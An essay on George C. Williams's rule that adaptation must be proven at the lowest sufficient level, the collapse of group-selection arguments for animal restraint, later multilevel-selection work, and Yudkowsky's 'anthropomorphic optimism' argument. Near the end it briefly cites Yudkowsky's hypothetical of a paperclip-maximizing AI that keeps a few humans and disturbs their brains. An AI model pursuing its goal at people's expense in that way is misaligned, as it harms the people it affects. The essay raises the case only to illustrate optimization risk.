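# George C. Williams's parsimony about adaptation and Yudkowsky's evolutionary reasoning

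## What did Williams mean by calling adaptation an onerous concept?

George C. Williams (1926–2010) was an American evolutionary biologist who spent most of his career at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. His book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) set a strict rule for when biologists may say that a feature of an organism exists for a purpose, and for whose benefit. He mainly argued against the belief, common among naturalists at the time, that animals show restraint, especially in breeding, for the good of their group or species. Most evolutionary biologists dropped that belief in the years after the book's publication. Since 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has retold the episode as a warning against predicting what an optimizing process will do from what a person would like it to do.

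Natural selection occurs when inherited differences among the members of a population affect how many of their offspring survive to breed. These differences lie in the genes, which often exist in several versions called alleles. An allele becomes more common with each generation if its carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do. The process has no foresight, and Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) point out in *Sex and Death* that it cannot favor a trait that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit.

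An adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped because of what the trait does. The trait's function is what selection favoured it for, and anything else it does, good or bad, is an effect. The heart's function is to pump blood, and the noise it makes is an effect, even though doctors find it useful.

### The good of the species

Biologists of the 1940s and 1950s knew all this, but many of them applied it loosely. Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, quotes Williams's recollection that textbooks of the time explained the mechanism of selection and then assumed that it promoted whatever was "in some way good". At the University of Chicago, Williams heard Alfred Emerson, an authority on termites, lecture on the role of death in evolution. Emerson believed that animals grow old and die to make room for their successors. Williams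 decided that if this was biology, he would be better off selling insurance. An allele that made its carriers die on schedule, so that other animals' young could have their food, would leave fewer copies than any allele that let its carriers live on and breed.

Warder Clyde Allee, an ecologist who studied why animals gather in groups, held a similar view. He considered the need for social contact a basic characteristic of life. In their 1949 ecology textbook, he and his co-authors noted that birds with high death rates tend to lay more eggs, and attributed the match to "natural selection of population units" (quoted in Ricklefs 2000, *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*). The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed the idea most fully in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He proposed that animals use territories and communal displays to gauge how crowded they are, and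 breed less when their numbers threaten the food supply.

Wynne-Edwards recognized that if restraint benefits the group but harms the individual, groups with restraint must have outlasted groups without it. Perrins (1964), in *Survival of Young Swifts in Relation to Brood-size*, quotes his complaint that biologists' faith in individual fecundity was "the chief obstacle to accepting the principle of intergroup selection". According to Stearns, Williams found it strange that others kept describing traits as good for the species without noticing that only selection among species could have produced such traits.

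In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the closing chapter of his book, Williams blamed the habit of explaining traits by their benefit to the species on a careless analogy with human organizations. A species outlives its members, as a nation does, so it is easy to think that a species also has interests which its members serve. One zoologist had written that conspicuous colours mark the "less valuable" members of a species, by which he must have meant less valuable to the species. Williams also suspected a mostly unconscious wish to find a moral order in nature, since animals that sacrificed themselves for their group would make nature more acceptable.

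### The ground rule

An onerous concept, in Williams's sense, lays a burden on whoever uses it. A biologist who calls something an adaptation owes evidence, and the debt grows with the size of the claim. The rule has three parts:

- Do not call an effect a function without evidence of design for producing it.
- Credit an adaptation to no higher a level of organization than the evidence requires. An adaptation of the individual is a smaller claim than an adaptation of the herd.
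- Assume that selection among alternative alleles within a population, which Williams named genic selection, is enough to explain the adaptation until the evidence shows that it is not.

The simplest illustrations concern effects. A flying fish that has glided over the waves benefits from falling back into the water, but gravity explains the fall. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, recalls another of Williams's examples, a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks through snow. Its paws flatten the snow and make later trips easier, but that doesn't show that fox paws are for flattening snow, because any paw would flatten it.

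So a benefit is not sufficient to show a function, and Williams held that it is not necessary either. He supposed that early humans had an instinct to pick the sweetest fruit within reach, which normally led them to ripe and nutritious food. He remarked that the same instinct now leads many people to eat more candy than fruit. The instinct may do them no good, but its function has not changed. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson write that to call a trait adaptive is to say that it promotes survival or reproduction from now on, whereas to call it an adaptation is to make a claim about its history.

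Williams took design as evidence that a trait has a function. He tested for design roughly as an engineer would, by asking whether the trait does its job with more precision, economy and efficiency than luck could explain. His model example, the eye, came from the theologian William Paley. The eye has transparent lenses, although most of the body is opaque. A dark membrane lies behind the lenses at the one distance where they form a sharp image, and a large nerve runs from the membrane to the brain. Each of these features could have been different without the others changing. Suppose that each of five such features had one chance in a hundred of suiting vision by accident. All five would then do so together once in ten billion cases. Williams took this kind of coincidence, which Paley had attributed to a creator, as evidence of a history of selection.

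The test is less exact than it looks from the arithmetic, because nobody can really assign those probabilities. Williams conceded that he was relying on an investigator's intuitive grasp of design, and he hoped that biologists would one day agree on formal criteria. Intuition can also miss functions. People watched fish for centuries without working out what the lateral line, a sense organ along the flank, was for.

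### Groups that benefit and groups that are built to benefit

Williams called a mechanism that promotes an individual's genetic success an organic adaptation. A biotic adaptation would be a mechanism designed for the success of a population or some larger group. He treated the second idea as meaningful and wrote that a biologist looking for such adaptations should look for coordinated teamwork in producing the group effect, or for mechanisms by which individuals sacrifice themselves for the group's benefit. Without either, the group effect is only the sum of what the members do for themselves.

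Wolves catch slow deer, so selection among individuals produces fast ones. A herd of fast deer loses fewer members than a slow herd would, but the herd's speed is only an average, which the speed of each deer already explains. In a herd with a biotic adaptation, by contrast, deer with keen senses might stand guard while the rest fed, and strong runners might act as decoys, drawing the wolves away at their own risk. That division of labour would be hard to explain as each deer looking after itself.

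The same reasoning applies to earthworms. Worms improve the soil as they feed, which benefits plants and other animals, perhaps including later worms. But every part of the gut can be explained by its role in feeding the worm. To show that soil improvement was also a function, a biologist would need to find a feature that made worms better at improving soil and that their own nutrition could not explain, such as passing far more earth through the body than a worm needs for food.

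Allee's flatworms were a harder case because there was an experiment. Allee put marine flatworms, which live in clusters, into fresh water, which kills them. Worms in large groups survived longer than worms alone because the worms, especially dying ones, released something into the water that protected the rest. Allee concluded that this chemical protection was a function of clustering. Williams accepted the result but not the inference, since sea worms are not normally crowded into a small dish of fresh water, and a dead body leaks whatever it contains. He would have changed his mind if the worms had drawn closer together when the water turned harmful, or had secreted a specific protective substance in response. One or two such findings would have been enough, which seems a fair and achievable standard.

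When a theatre catches fire, each person sensibly runs for the exit, but together they jam the doors and many die. Nobody supposes that the crowd has a mechanism for killing its members. The harm is the sum of individual actions, and benefits to groups can arise in the same way. Evidence of a group function would be people filing out in a set order, with some holding back at their own peril so that the rest could get through.

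Explaining a behaviour by its benefit to individuals sometimes takes ingenuity. When wolves attack musk oxen, the adult males form a ring facing outwards, with the females and young inside. The males appear to be defending the herd. Sober, in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, recounts Williams's alternative, which is that an animal does best to stand its ground against a predator that is relatively small and to flee from one that is relatively large. Wolves are small enough for the big males to face but large enough that the smaller animals retreat behind them. If Williams was right, prey of different sizes should also respond differently to the same predator elsewhere, which observers can check. His proposal was still a conjecture, and showing that an explanation of this kind is possible does not show that it is right.

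Williams thought that some groups, such as a beehive or a family of nesting birds, plainly have a functional organization, but he saw no reason to recognize one in a swarm of moths around a lamp. He granted that some groups may have an organization too subtle for observers to detect, but held that biologists should not credit a group with one until they have definite evidence. Even where the organization was plain, he did not infer that group selection among hives or families must have produced it. The members are close relatives, so an allele that makes its carrier help the others often helps copies of itself, and genic selection can favour it. Under Williams's rule, a biologist who has recognized a design first tries to explain it by the selection of alleles, counting other animals as part of the environment in which the alleles compete. If that attempt fails, Williams allowed, the biologist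 may explore group selection, "or even mystical causes if he is so inclined".

### Small broods without restraint

Breeding was the most important case because animals strongly appear to restrain it. Many birds lay two or three eggs when they could physically lay more. The ornithologist Alexander Skutch argued that tropical birds lay few eggs because the adults live long and the population needs few replacements. The passages in Ricklefs show that he was appalled by the alternative, in which animals spend all their strength on young that mostly starve or are eaten by predators.

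David Lack, a British ornithologist, had already proposed in 1947 that birds with small clutches are not restraining their reproduction. Chicks share the food that their parents can carry, so each extra chick lowers the others' chances of surviving. If *b* is the number of chicks and *s*(*b*) is the chance that each one survives, the parents can expect *b* × *s*(*b*) survivors, a number that can fall as *b* rises. For example, if we invent figures and set *s*(*b*) to 1 − *b*/10, a brood of five yields 2.5 survivors on average and a brood of eight yields only 1.6. Alleles for laying eight eggs would then die out, even without selection between groups.

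Lack's swifts at Oxford behaved much like this. Swifts feed on flying insects, which are scarce in bad weather. David and Elizabeth Lack reported in *The Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (1951) that broods of two produced more young than broods of three in three bad summers, while broods of three produced more in two good summers. Lack's follow-up, *Further Notes on the Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (1956), found that parents raised every chick in broods of three only in fine summers. Wynne-Edwards disputed what the Oxford records showed about natural clutches. Lack replied in *Significance of Clutch-size in Swift and Grouse* (1964) that Wynne-Edwards had confused the number of eggs laid with the number of chicks in the nest, which the researchers had often changed themselves.

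Moving chicks between nests is the standard way to test Lack's idea. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991) reviewed such experiments in *Clutch Size* and found that in most bird studies the usual clutch was equal to the most productive size or a little smaller. The shortfall needs explaining, and in some populations it is larger. A McGraw Hill teaching text describes an Oxford study in which birds laid eight eggs on average, while nests with twelve produced the most surviving young. A believer in restraint could cite that gap as evidence.

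Williams's explanation was that a parent may wear itself out on one brood and not live to raise another. Reginald Moreau had suggested the same in 1944, comparing broods of four with broods of five. With the invented survival figures above, a brood of five yields 2.5 young a year and a brood of four yields 2.4. If a parent raising five each year has a 50% chance of living to the next season, it will breed for 2 seasons on average and produce 5 young in its lifetime. If a parent raising four has a 60% chance, it will breed for 2.5 seasons and produce 6. The individual parent therefore leaves more young by raising the smaller brood each year.

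Biologists need evidence that raising a larger brood reduces parents' later reproduction. A biologist who simply assumed a reduction large enough to explain the observed brood size would be assuming an advantage to the individual, as Allee had assumed one to the group. Researchers can measure the reduction by following parents after they have raised broods of different sizes. A brood size would be evidence for group restraint if it persisted even though it left parents with fewer surviving offspring over their lifetimes than a larger one would have.

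### What kind of parsimony is this?

Williams defended his preference for lower levels as a matter of parsimony, the maxim (often called Ockham's razor) that an explanation should assume no more than it must. Sober asks why the more parsimonious explanation should be more likely to be true, a question that Williams did not take up. His reconstruction uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Given evidence *E*, one hypothesis is more probable than another exactly when

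P(*E* | *H*₁) × P(*H*₁) > P(*E* | *H*₂) × P(*H*₂).

P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*H*) is the hypothesis's probability before considering the evidence. Let *H*₁ be Williams's account of the musk oxen and *H*₂ the account that herds with defensive rings outlasted herds without them. An observer would expect the ring under either account, so seeing it doesn't favor one over the other, and the choice depends on P(*H*₁) and P(*H*₂). On Sober's reading, Williams gave group selection a low prior probability because it needs conditions he judged to be rare, such as groups that differ enough and that die out or multiply fast enough.

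That makes the razor an implicit biological claim, which seems right. So if field workers show that some insect lives in groups of the required kind, the general rarity of such groups is no longer a reason to doubt group selection in that insect. The flying fish example doesn't depend on the razor, because selection requires variation and there were presumably never any weightless fish for the heavy ones to outcompete. In a later essay in *Philosophy in Science*, Sober (2022) also objects to the choice of rival hypotheses. "Individual selection alone" is simpler than "individual and group selection together", but so is "group selection alone", and parsimony cannot decide between the two simple hypotheses.

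Williams's second defence of the simple theory does not require it to be true. He compared the theory to John Dalton's atomic theory. All six of Dalton's postulates turned out to be wrong or inaccurate, but chemistry gained enormously from them because they were definite enough to be proved wrong. In the same way, biologists will find out where genic selection breaks down if they apply it without compromise, but not if they invoke the good of the species whenever it is convenient.

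Neither defence establishes that group adaptations do not exist. The rule assigns the burden of proof, and one could accept it and still find a herd with sentinels and decoys. Williams also claimed that group adaptations do not in fact exist, and said that this claim seldom rested on parsimony alone. His best test was the sex ratio. As Sober explains it, selection for the good of the group should produce an excess of females when food is plentiful, since a few males can fertilize them all, and an excess of males when food is scarce. Selection on individuals should keep the ratio even, because parents who produce the rarer sex have more grandchildren. Williams believed that sex ratios were always even, so he declared the matter settled.

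Williams did not know that many species have an excess of females. Sober regards the argument as otherwise very good, and its failure counts against Williams's factual claim that group adaptations don't exist, but not against his parsimony rule. Sober and Wilson, who think group adaptations do exist, recommend as common ground what they call Williams's Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. Williams softened his denial of group adaptations in 1992.

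## When can selection between groups produce restraint, and what happened when it was tried?

Williams accepted that some groups die out while others multiply, and that this could in principle favour restraint. He doubted that it happens fast enough, or among enough groups, to matter. A population of birds replaces its members every few years, but the population may last for hundreds of generations. Suppose an allele for restraint reduces its carriers' offspring by 5% in each generation. If half of a group carries the allele at first, only about 7% will carry it fifty generations later, so most of the restraint will be gone before it can help the group survive.

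Groups are also few. A species may have millions of members but only dozens of separate populations, and in small numbers luck easily outweighs an advantage. Suppose that over some period, five populations that practise restraint each have a 10% chance of dying out, and five that do not each have a 20% chance. Halving the risk is a very large advantage by the standards of natural selection, yet about half the time the restrained populations would suffer at least as many extinctions as the others. Among millions of individuals with the same odds, the advantage would show every time.

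Williams found one case of group selection convincing. Some house mice carry versions of a stretch of chromosome that geneticists call t-alleles. A male with one t-allele and one normal allele should pass each to half of his offspring, but the t-allele gets into about 95% of his sperm. With some versions, mice that have two t-alleles die before birth, and with others, males that have two are sterile. The share of adults carrying a lethal version should settle at 1 − √(1/*m* − 1), where *m* is the fraction of a male carrier's sperm that contain the allele. When *m* is 0.95, that share is 77%.

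Richard Lewontin and L. C. Dunn found t-alleles to be rarer in wild mice than such calculations predict, and looked to the small size of breeding groups for an explanation. In a small group, every male may by chance inherit two copies of a sterilizing version. The group then leaves no young, and its t-alleles disappear with it. *Groups on Groups* (Lloyd, 2000) recounts that Lewontin used the case to argue that selection can act at several levels at once. It is a modest precedent for Wynne-Edwards, because making a harmful allele rarer through group extinction is much easier than building a mechanism that makes animals breed less.

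### The arithmetic of sacrifice

Restraint is a form of altruism in the biologist's sense, behaviour that lowers an animal's own reproduction and raises that of others. But the others need not be altruists. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare will feed the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that altruism can still spread if *C*/*B* < F_ST, where *C* is the altruist's loss in reproduction, *B* is the gain to others, and F_ST measures how far groups differ genetically.

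The condition is easy to derive when the whole group, including the altruist, shares the benefit. Let *p* be the share of altruists in a group, and let *x* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else. An animal's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, is then

*w* = 1 + *Bp* − *Cx*.

Altruists become more common overall if they have more offspring than average, which is to say if the covariance of *w* and *x* is positive. Members of the same group all have the same *p*, so the benefit contributes to the covariance only through differences between groups:

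Cov(*w*, *x*) = *B* × Var(*p*) − *C* × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*),

where *p̄* is the share of altruists in the whole population. This is positive when *C*/*B* is less than Var(*p*) / *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), and that ratio is F_ST. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of non-altruists.

In this example, two groups have 100 members each, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. The variance of *p* is 0.09 and *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36. *B* is 1 and *C* is 0.1.

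| | Altruists among parents | Altruists' offspring | Others' offspring | Altruists among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 136 | 36 | 79.1% |
| Second group | 20% | 22 | 96 | 18.6% |
| Both together | 50% | 158 | 132 | 54.5% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more altruists has 172 offspring and the other has 118. If the cost rises to 0.4, which is above F_ST, altruists fall to 49.2% of the total.

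If the two groups never mixed over many rounds, altruists would keep losing ground in each until they had almost vanished from both. For altruism to spread, altruists must keep ending up in different groups from the rest, and random grouping separates them only weakly. When *n* unrelated founders come together at random, F_ST is on average about 1/*n*, so the condition becomes *C* < *B*/*n*. *B*/*n* is the altruist's own share of the benefit it provides, so in randomly formed groups altruism spreads only if the altruist gains more than it loses, which is hardly a sacrifice. For real sacrifice to spread, group members must be more alike than chance would make them, as relatives are.

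Yudkowsky thinks the condition very unlikely to hold for foxes, and he cites a simulation to show how narrow the range of suitable conditions is. In the simulation, altruism costs 3% of fitness, groups of pure altruists do twice as well as purely selfish groups, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace 20% of deaths. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the group size or the cost doubles, selfishness takes over completely. If the benefit halves, it takes over completely or nearly so. Comparing the cost-benefit ratio with the rough value of 1/*n* gives much the same results. With 25 members, 1/*n* is 0.04, just above the ratio of 0.03, and any of the three changes makes the ratio larger than 1/*n*.

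Defenders of group selection reply that such models assume too little difference between groups. In John Maynard Smith's influential 1964 model, mice found colonies in haystacks, and altruists are assumed to die out before the mice disperse if even one founder of their haystack was selfish. When David Sloan Wilson assumed instead that altruists only decline in mixed groups, altruism evolved readily. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) also describes a simulation by Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam that is close to what Wynne-Edwards proposed. Its animals signal when they are crowded and may breed less in response. Those that ignore the signal do better locally but tend to exhaust the food in their patch and die, and prudent animals persist in the population as a whole. The patches form through eating and breeding, so they don't depend on chance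 differences in who founded each group.

This shows that restraint is mathematically possible, which neither Williams nor Yudkowsky denied. Fieldwork would have to establish whether real foxes live in patches like these.

### Wade's beetles

Michael Wade, a population biologist at the University of Chicago, imposed selection between groups in the laboratory. His paper *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) describes an experiment on flour beetles, which eat one another's young. Each treatment had 48 populations, each started with 16 adults. Wade counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next 48 populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In the controls every population founded one successor, so selection could act only among the beetles inside each container.

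The selected treatments diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, and the difference at times exceeded 200%. The controls had no selection between groups, yet they fell from more than 200 adults to near 50 over nine rounds, so competition among individuals was already driving numbers down. The large populations are the better evidence that group selection can overcome individual selection, because selection for large numbers worked against this decline, while selection for small numbers worked with it.

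Yudkowsky describes only the populations selected for small numbers. He writes that, rather than living in peace with enough food for all, "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Wade's own account is more mixed, with changes in fecundity (the number of eggs laid), development time, body weight and cannibalism. On average, the populations selected for small numbers matched or beat the controls on every measured trait expected to raise numbers, and their adults ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than control adults did. This puzzled Wade, because these populations had far fewer adults. The explanation was that they had become small in different ways, which the averages did not show. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some developed more slowly, and some laid fewer eggs. Five of the nine traits differed significantly among these populations.

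Yudkowsky is right that selection for small populations produced cannibals, but he omits the populations that laid fewer eggs, as the group selectionists he describes would have predicted. He also says that the cannibals preferred female larvae. Killing daughters would hold down later generations more than killing sons, but Wade reported no such preference in his 1976 paper, the only report of the experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

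Laying fewer eggs is restraint in the plain sense of breeding less, but Wynne-Edwards meant a response to crowding. Low average fecundity could just as well come from poor health or inbreeding, a real possibility in populations that start again from 16 beetles every 37 days. Williams's ground rule would require some sign of design, such as females that lay fewer eggs when crowded and more when they have room, and that do so for the benefit of the group. Slow development is an even weaker candidate for restraint, since a beetle that is still a pupa on day 37 isn't counted.

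Wade selected beetle populations for having few adults, whether or not they were well fed. Wynne-Edwards had proposed a different process, in which restraint saved a group by preserving its food. Wade's beetle populations would have gained nothing from saving flour. The experiment is good evidence that groups can respond to selection, and that they may respond in several ways at once, but it is much weaker evidence about what famine would select for among foxes.

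David Sloan Wilson's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series on the site ProSocial World, describes an experiment on hens that had a gentler outcome. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that would lay more eggs in shared cages. When breeders chose the most productive hen from each cage, production fell, because these hens were bullies that suppressed their cage-mates' laying. When Muir bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations and the hens became peaceful. Each cage held sisters, so the cages differed from one another more than random groups would, as the condition on F_ST requires. Fighting reduces a cage's total egg production, so selecting for that total favoured peaceful hens. In the beetles, selecting for low numbers favoured both low fecundity and cannibalism, because either can reduce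 the count.

Wilson rejects the complaint that laboratory conditions are too artificial to count. He argues that experimenters often form groups much as nature might, and that a critic who dislikes one set of conditions can try another. This is a fair reply to a general dismissal of laboratory experiments, but Wade and Muir also chose which groups would breed, which no experimenter does for wild populations.

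### One sum, two ways of counting

Multilevel selection, the modern theory that grew out of this work, divides evolutionary change into the effect of selection within groups and the effect of selection between them. In the two groups of 100, with a cost of 0.1, selection within groups lowers the altruists' share by 1.1 percentage points and selection between groups raises it by 5.6, so the share rises from 50% to 54.5%.

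Kin selection theory gives the same total through a different calculation. In W. D. Hamilton's theory of 1964, altruism spreads when the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of those who receive it, exceeds the cost. Here relatedness is 0.36, the benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.1, so altruism spreads. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used covariances to show how such models are related. Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, quotes the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha, who wrote in 2014 that most researchers on social evolution appeared to regard the two approaches as equivalent. Wilson thinks the equivalence may hold only for simple models, and that the multilevel method works better in more complex ones.

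People still argue about group selection even though the sums agree. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that some models of group selection merely describe individual selection in a group setting. The modeller leaves whatever an animal gains from its group's success out of its individual fitness, and then needs a second level of selection to account for that gain. Wilson criticises the opposite habit, which he calls the averaging fallacy, of averaging fitness over all groups, finding that altruists come out ahead, and concluding that group selection played no part. In the example, altruists have 1.58 offspring each on average and the others 1.32, so altruists are fitter on Pinker's accounting. Wilson would point out that they are less fit than their neighbours in both groups. Both descriptions are correct, and no observation of these animals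 could decide between them.

Some of Pinker's other objections are about facts. He argues that natural selection explains apparent design only where things copy themselves, with random errors, over many generations. Tribes, religions and empires mostly don't copy themselves this way. The Roman Empire grew large, but it did not leave a line of slightly altered daughter empires that outnumbered their rivals. This seems right about empires, but it is a weaker objection to group selection in general, because Wade's beetle populations did found daughter populations that inherited their characteristics.

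Pinker also proposes a test for humans. If selection between groups had shaped people to sacrifice themselves, they should do so spontaneously and without reward, whereas individual selection predicts that guaranteed self-sacrifice will come from coercion or manipulation. He attributes a worker bee's death in defense of its hive to the genes it shares with the queen. A multilevel theorist would count the hive as a group and call this group selection. When Williams denied group adaptations in 1966, he explicitly excluded families from that claim, so part of the later dispute was about cases he had never meant to cover.

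### Sex ratios and Williams's later views

The evidence that shifted Williams's view came from the sex ratio, the test he had thought settled the matter. In some insects and mites, a few females start a group, their offspring mate with one another there, and the mated daughters leave to start new groups. Within a group, a mother who produces more sons than the others gains, because her sons father more of the next generation. But a group with more daughters sends out more founders. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that with *n* founding mothers the stable share of sons is (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is a quarter for two mothers and 45% for ten. These shares fall between an even ratio and the large excess of females that would be best for the group.

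David Sloan Wilson and Robert Colwell argued in 1981 that such biased sex ratios are products of group selection. Williams came to agree, accepting in *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels and Challenges* (1992) that selection within a group with too many females favours males, and that only selection among groups can maintain the excess. According to Lloyd, Williams had already conceded in 1985 that properties of groups can play a causal part in evolution, especially over very long periods, but he treated whether groups acquire adaptations of their own as a separate question. Maynard Smith made a similar concession in 1987, but still saw no reason to expect groups to evolve traits that ensure their survival unless they are isolated enough "for like to beget like".

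Philosophers have since emphasized that separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024) treats confusing the two questions as the most common mistake in reading models of group selection. Selection may act on groups for a long time and only change how common existing traits are, without building anything that would pass Williams's test for design.

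Biologists still disagree about how much group selection matters in nature. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues searched the literature in January 2025 and counted 280 studies that supported multilevel selection, 180 in laboratories and 100 in the field. The oldest date from 1976, the year of co-author Wade's beetle paper. A study counted as support if researchers explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if individual selection was stronger, and a few of the 280 found that the group hardly mattered. The most useful figures come from 25 studies that measured selection on individuals and on groups in the same populations, in which the two were similar in strength. This is hard to reconcile with Williams's view in 1966 that selection between groups is almost always negligible. Marín and colleagues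 acknowledge that journals prefer positive results. Biologists who look for selection on groups also probably choose species in which they expect to find it.

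## What does Yudkowsky conclude from the failure of group selectionism?

Yudkowsky was more interested in why capable biologists had expected groups to evolve restraint than in whether groups can. He retold the dispute in 2007 and 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in essays that later moved to the forum LessWrong. In a comment under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he explained that the essay had needed so much background on evolution that he moved it into separate posts. One of these became *An Alien God*, which is also on Read the Sequences.

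*An Alien God* is about people who accept evolution but imagine that it gives animals whatever would help them. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. They will not breed again, so an easier death would not reduce the number of their offspring, and a human designer might well give them one for that reason. But an allele that eased an old elephant's death would leave no more copies than one that didn't, so selection does not tend to spread it. Yudkowsky says amateurs go wrong by first thinking of an improvement they would like and then looking for a reason it would raise reproductive success.

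He thinks Wynne-Edwards and Allee did the same. Suppose a hobbyist builds a toy ecology, and the foxes eat all the rabbits and starve. The annoyed owner would fix the toy by limiting the foxes' breeding. According to Yudkowsky, the biologists wanted real foxes to have the same limit, and once they found that group selection seemed to provide it, they never asked what else group selection might produce.

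### The argument in steps

The fullest version is in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). A tribe expects a food shortage, and somebody proposes that each couple have only one child. Nobody proposes that couples have as many children as they can and then hunt and eat one another's, daughters first. The tribe doesn't weigh this plan and reject it, because the plan never comes to mind. Natural selection has no such aversion. Yudkowsky expects alleles for breeding freely and eating the neighbours' young to replace alleles for holding back, and he sees no reason why either should be the harder mutation to come by. His argument runs roughly as follows:

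1. People who try to predict a process have to think of possibilities, and a human brain mostly comes up with options that rank high in its owner's preferences.
2. Natural selection favours alleles according to how many copies they leave.
3. Unless the two rankings happen to agree, an option's coming to mind first is no evidence that selection will produce it.
4. People then look for reasons why selection would produce it, and they can nearly always find some.
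5. Those reasons hide the bad step without repairing it. The conclusion is still the one they would have reached by assuming that evolution thinks like a person.

Yudkowsky calls anything that steers outcomes toward some criterion an "optimization process", so he means his argument to cover more than evolution. He calls it "anthropomorphic optimism" to expect such a process to choose what a human would prefer.

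The fourth step relies on the claim in *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007) that people can argue from practically any goal to practically any action. Yudkowsky suggests that this talent evolved in tribal politics, where it helped people persuade others that the good of the tribe required a rival's death. It is hard to catch anyone doing this in modern politics, because nobody has an independent way to know what the good of a country requires. He argues that natural selection provides an independent check. Reproductive success alone shaped its products, so we can compare what people argued selection would do with what it did.

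Yudkowsky's use of biology is clever, but his comparison with Wade's beetle experiment shows less about the biologists' reasoning than he concludes. The experiment did not test Wynne-Edwards's prediction, and it did not produce only cannibals.

In a follow-up the next day, he calculated how unlikely a wished-for outcome is before any evidence for it. If specifying an outcome takes ten bits, or ten yes-or-no choices that must all go the right way, a process unrelated to that outcome will produce it with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A clever argument hardly improves those odds if people can find one for almost anything. As a made-up example, suppose they find a persuasive argument for 90% of true hypotheses and 80% of false ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises the probability only to about 1 in 910. An observation a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis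 is true than if it is false would raise it to nearly one half.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should try not to let their wishes suggest hypotheses. Scientists usually allow ideas to come from anywhere, as long as somebody tests them afterwards. He thought this too lenient, because people tend to look for support for ideas they already have, and they demand less proof of ideas they like. He had conceded in *The Tragedy* that a bad source doesn't make an idea false, since even the world's stupidest person may say that the sun is shining, so his advice is a precaution against human bias. It seems excessive where ideas are easy to test, as they are for an ornithologist who can move chicks between nests, and more reasonable where a wrong forecast would be harmful and nobody can check it in time.

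People had told Yudkowsky that an AI built only to make paperclips would keep humanity alive, because diverse minds are good for creativity. He answered that even if human ideas were useful to the AI, nothing would make it stop at the first arrangement that people like. It might get more from keeping twenty people and randomly disturbing their brains.

### Where Yudkowsky and Williams differ

Yudkowsky knew Williams's book. *An Alien God* quotes Williams's remark that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for people's benefit, and a footnote cites the 1966 book. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* (2007) quotes the book at more length, but on another subject, Williams's argument that selection adds information to the genes in each generation while mutation destroys some, and that the loss grows with the amount stored, so that amount must have a limit. *The Tragedy* gives 1966 as the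 year when biologists' thinking changed but doesn't say who changed it, and Williams's name comes up only in the comments. None of these essays contains the phrase "onerous concept" or states Williams's rule about levels of organization. The closest Yudkowsky comes is a rule of thumb that an amateur should never postulate group selection, which he gives in the comment where he describes splitting up the essay.

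Williams and Yudkowsky also object to different mistakes. Williams usually starts with an observed trait and a benefit it brings, and denies that the benefit shows what the trait is for. Yudkowsky objects to how people come to consider a trait they expect to find. Allee, for example, learned of the benefit to his flatworms from an experiment, not from wishful thinking. If Williams was right, Allee's error was to call that benefit a function.

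Williams's parsimony also applies to claims that few people would wish were true, which Yudkowsky's warning doesn't cover. If a zoologist claimed that fish eat their weakest young to keep the shoal healthy, Williams would want evidence that the habit benefits the shoal, since the fish that eats the young gets a meal.

Williams suspected that biologists wanted to find a moral order in nature, which is close to Yudkowsky's diagnosis. But he offered this as a reason why they had gone wrong, and his case against them would hold without it, whereas Yudkowsky's case depends on it much more.

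### Did the biologists start from a wish?

Yudkowsky's evidence for this is thin. He wrote in the follow-up that he had not known the original group selectionists and was going by similar mistakes he had made as a teenager and had since watched others make. In *The Tragedy* he says he has forgotten which species the dispute was about, except that it wasn't foxes and rabbits. The biologists' own writings offer better support. Skutch, for example, expressed horror at the thought of birds raising young mostly to starve.

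But the group selectionists also had observations to explain. One commenter pointed out that elephants and lions have few young at a time compared with frogs and spiders, so anyone might conclude that something restrains them. Allee and his co-authors had noticed that birds with high death rates lay more eggs. There was also some theory from Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics and a colleague of Allee's at Chicago, who had sketched in 1945 how selection among small, partly isolated populations might spread a trait that puts its bearers at a disadvantage.

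Wilson (2024) suggests a different origin in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*. Before Darwin, Christians assumed that God had made nature harmonious at every level, and many biologists after Darwin still assumed that groups, species and ecosystems are well organized. A biologist could inherit this assumption from his teachers without wishing nature to be harmonious.

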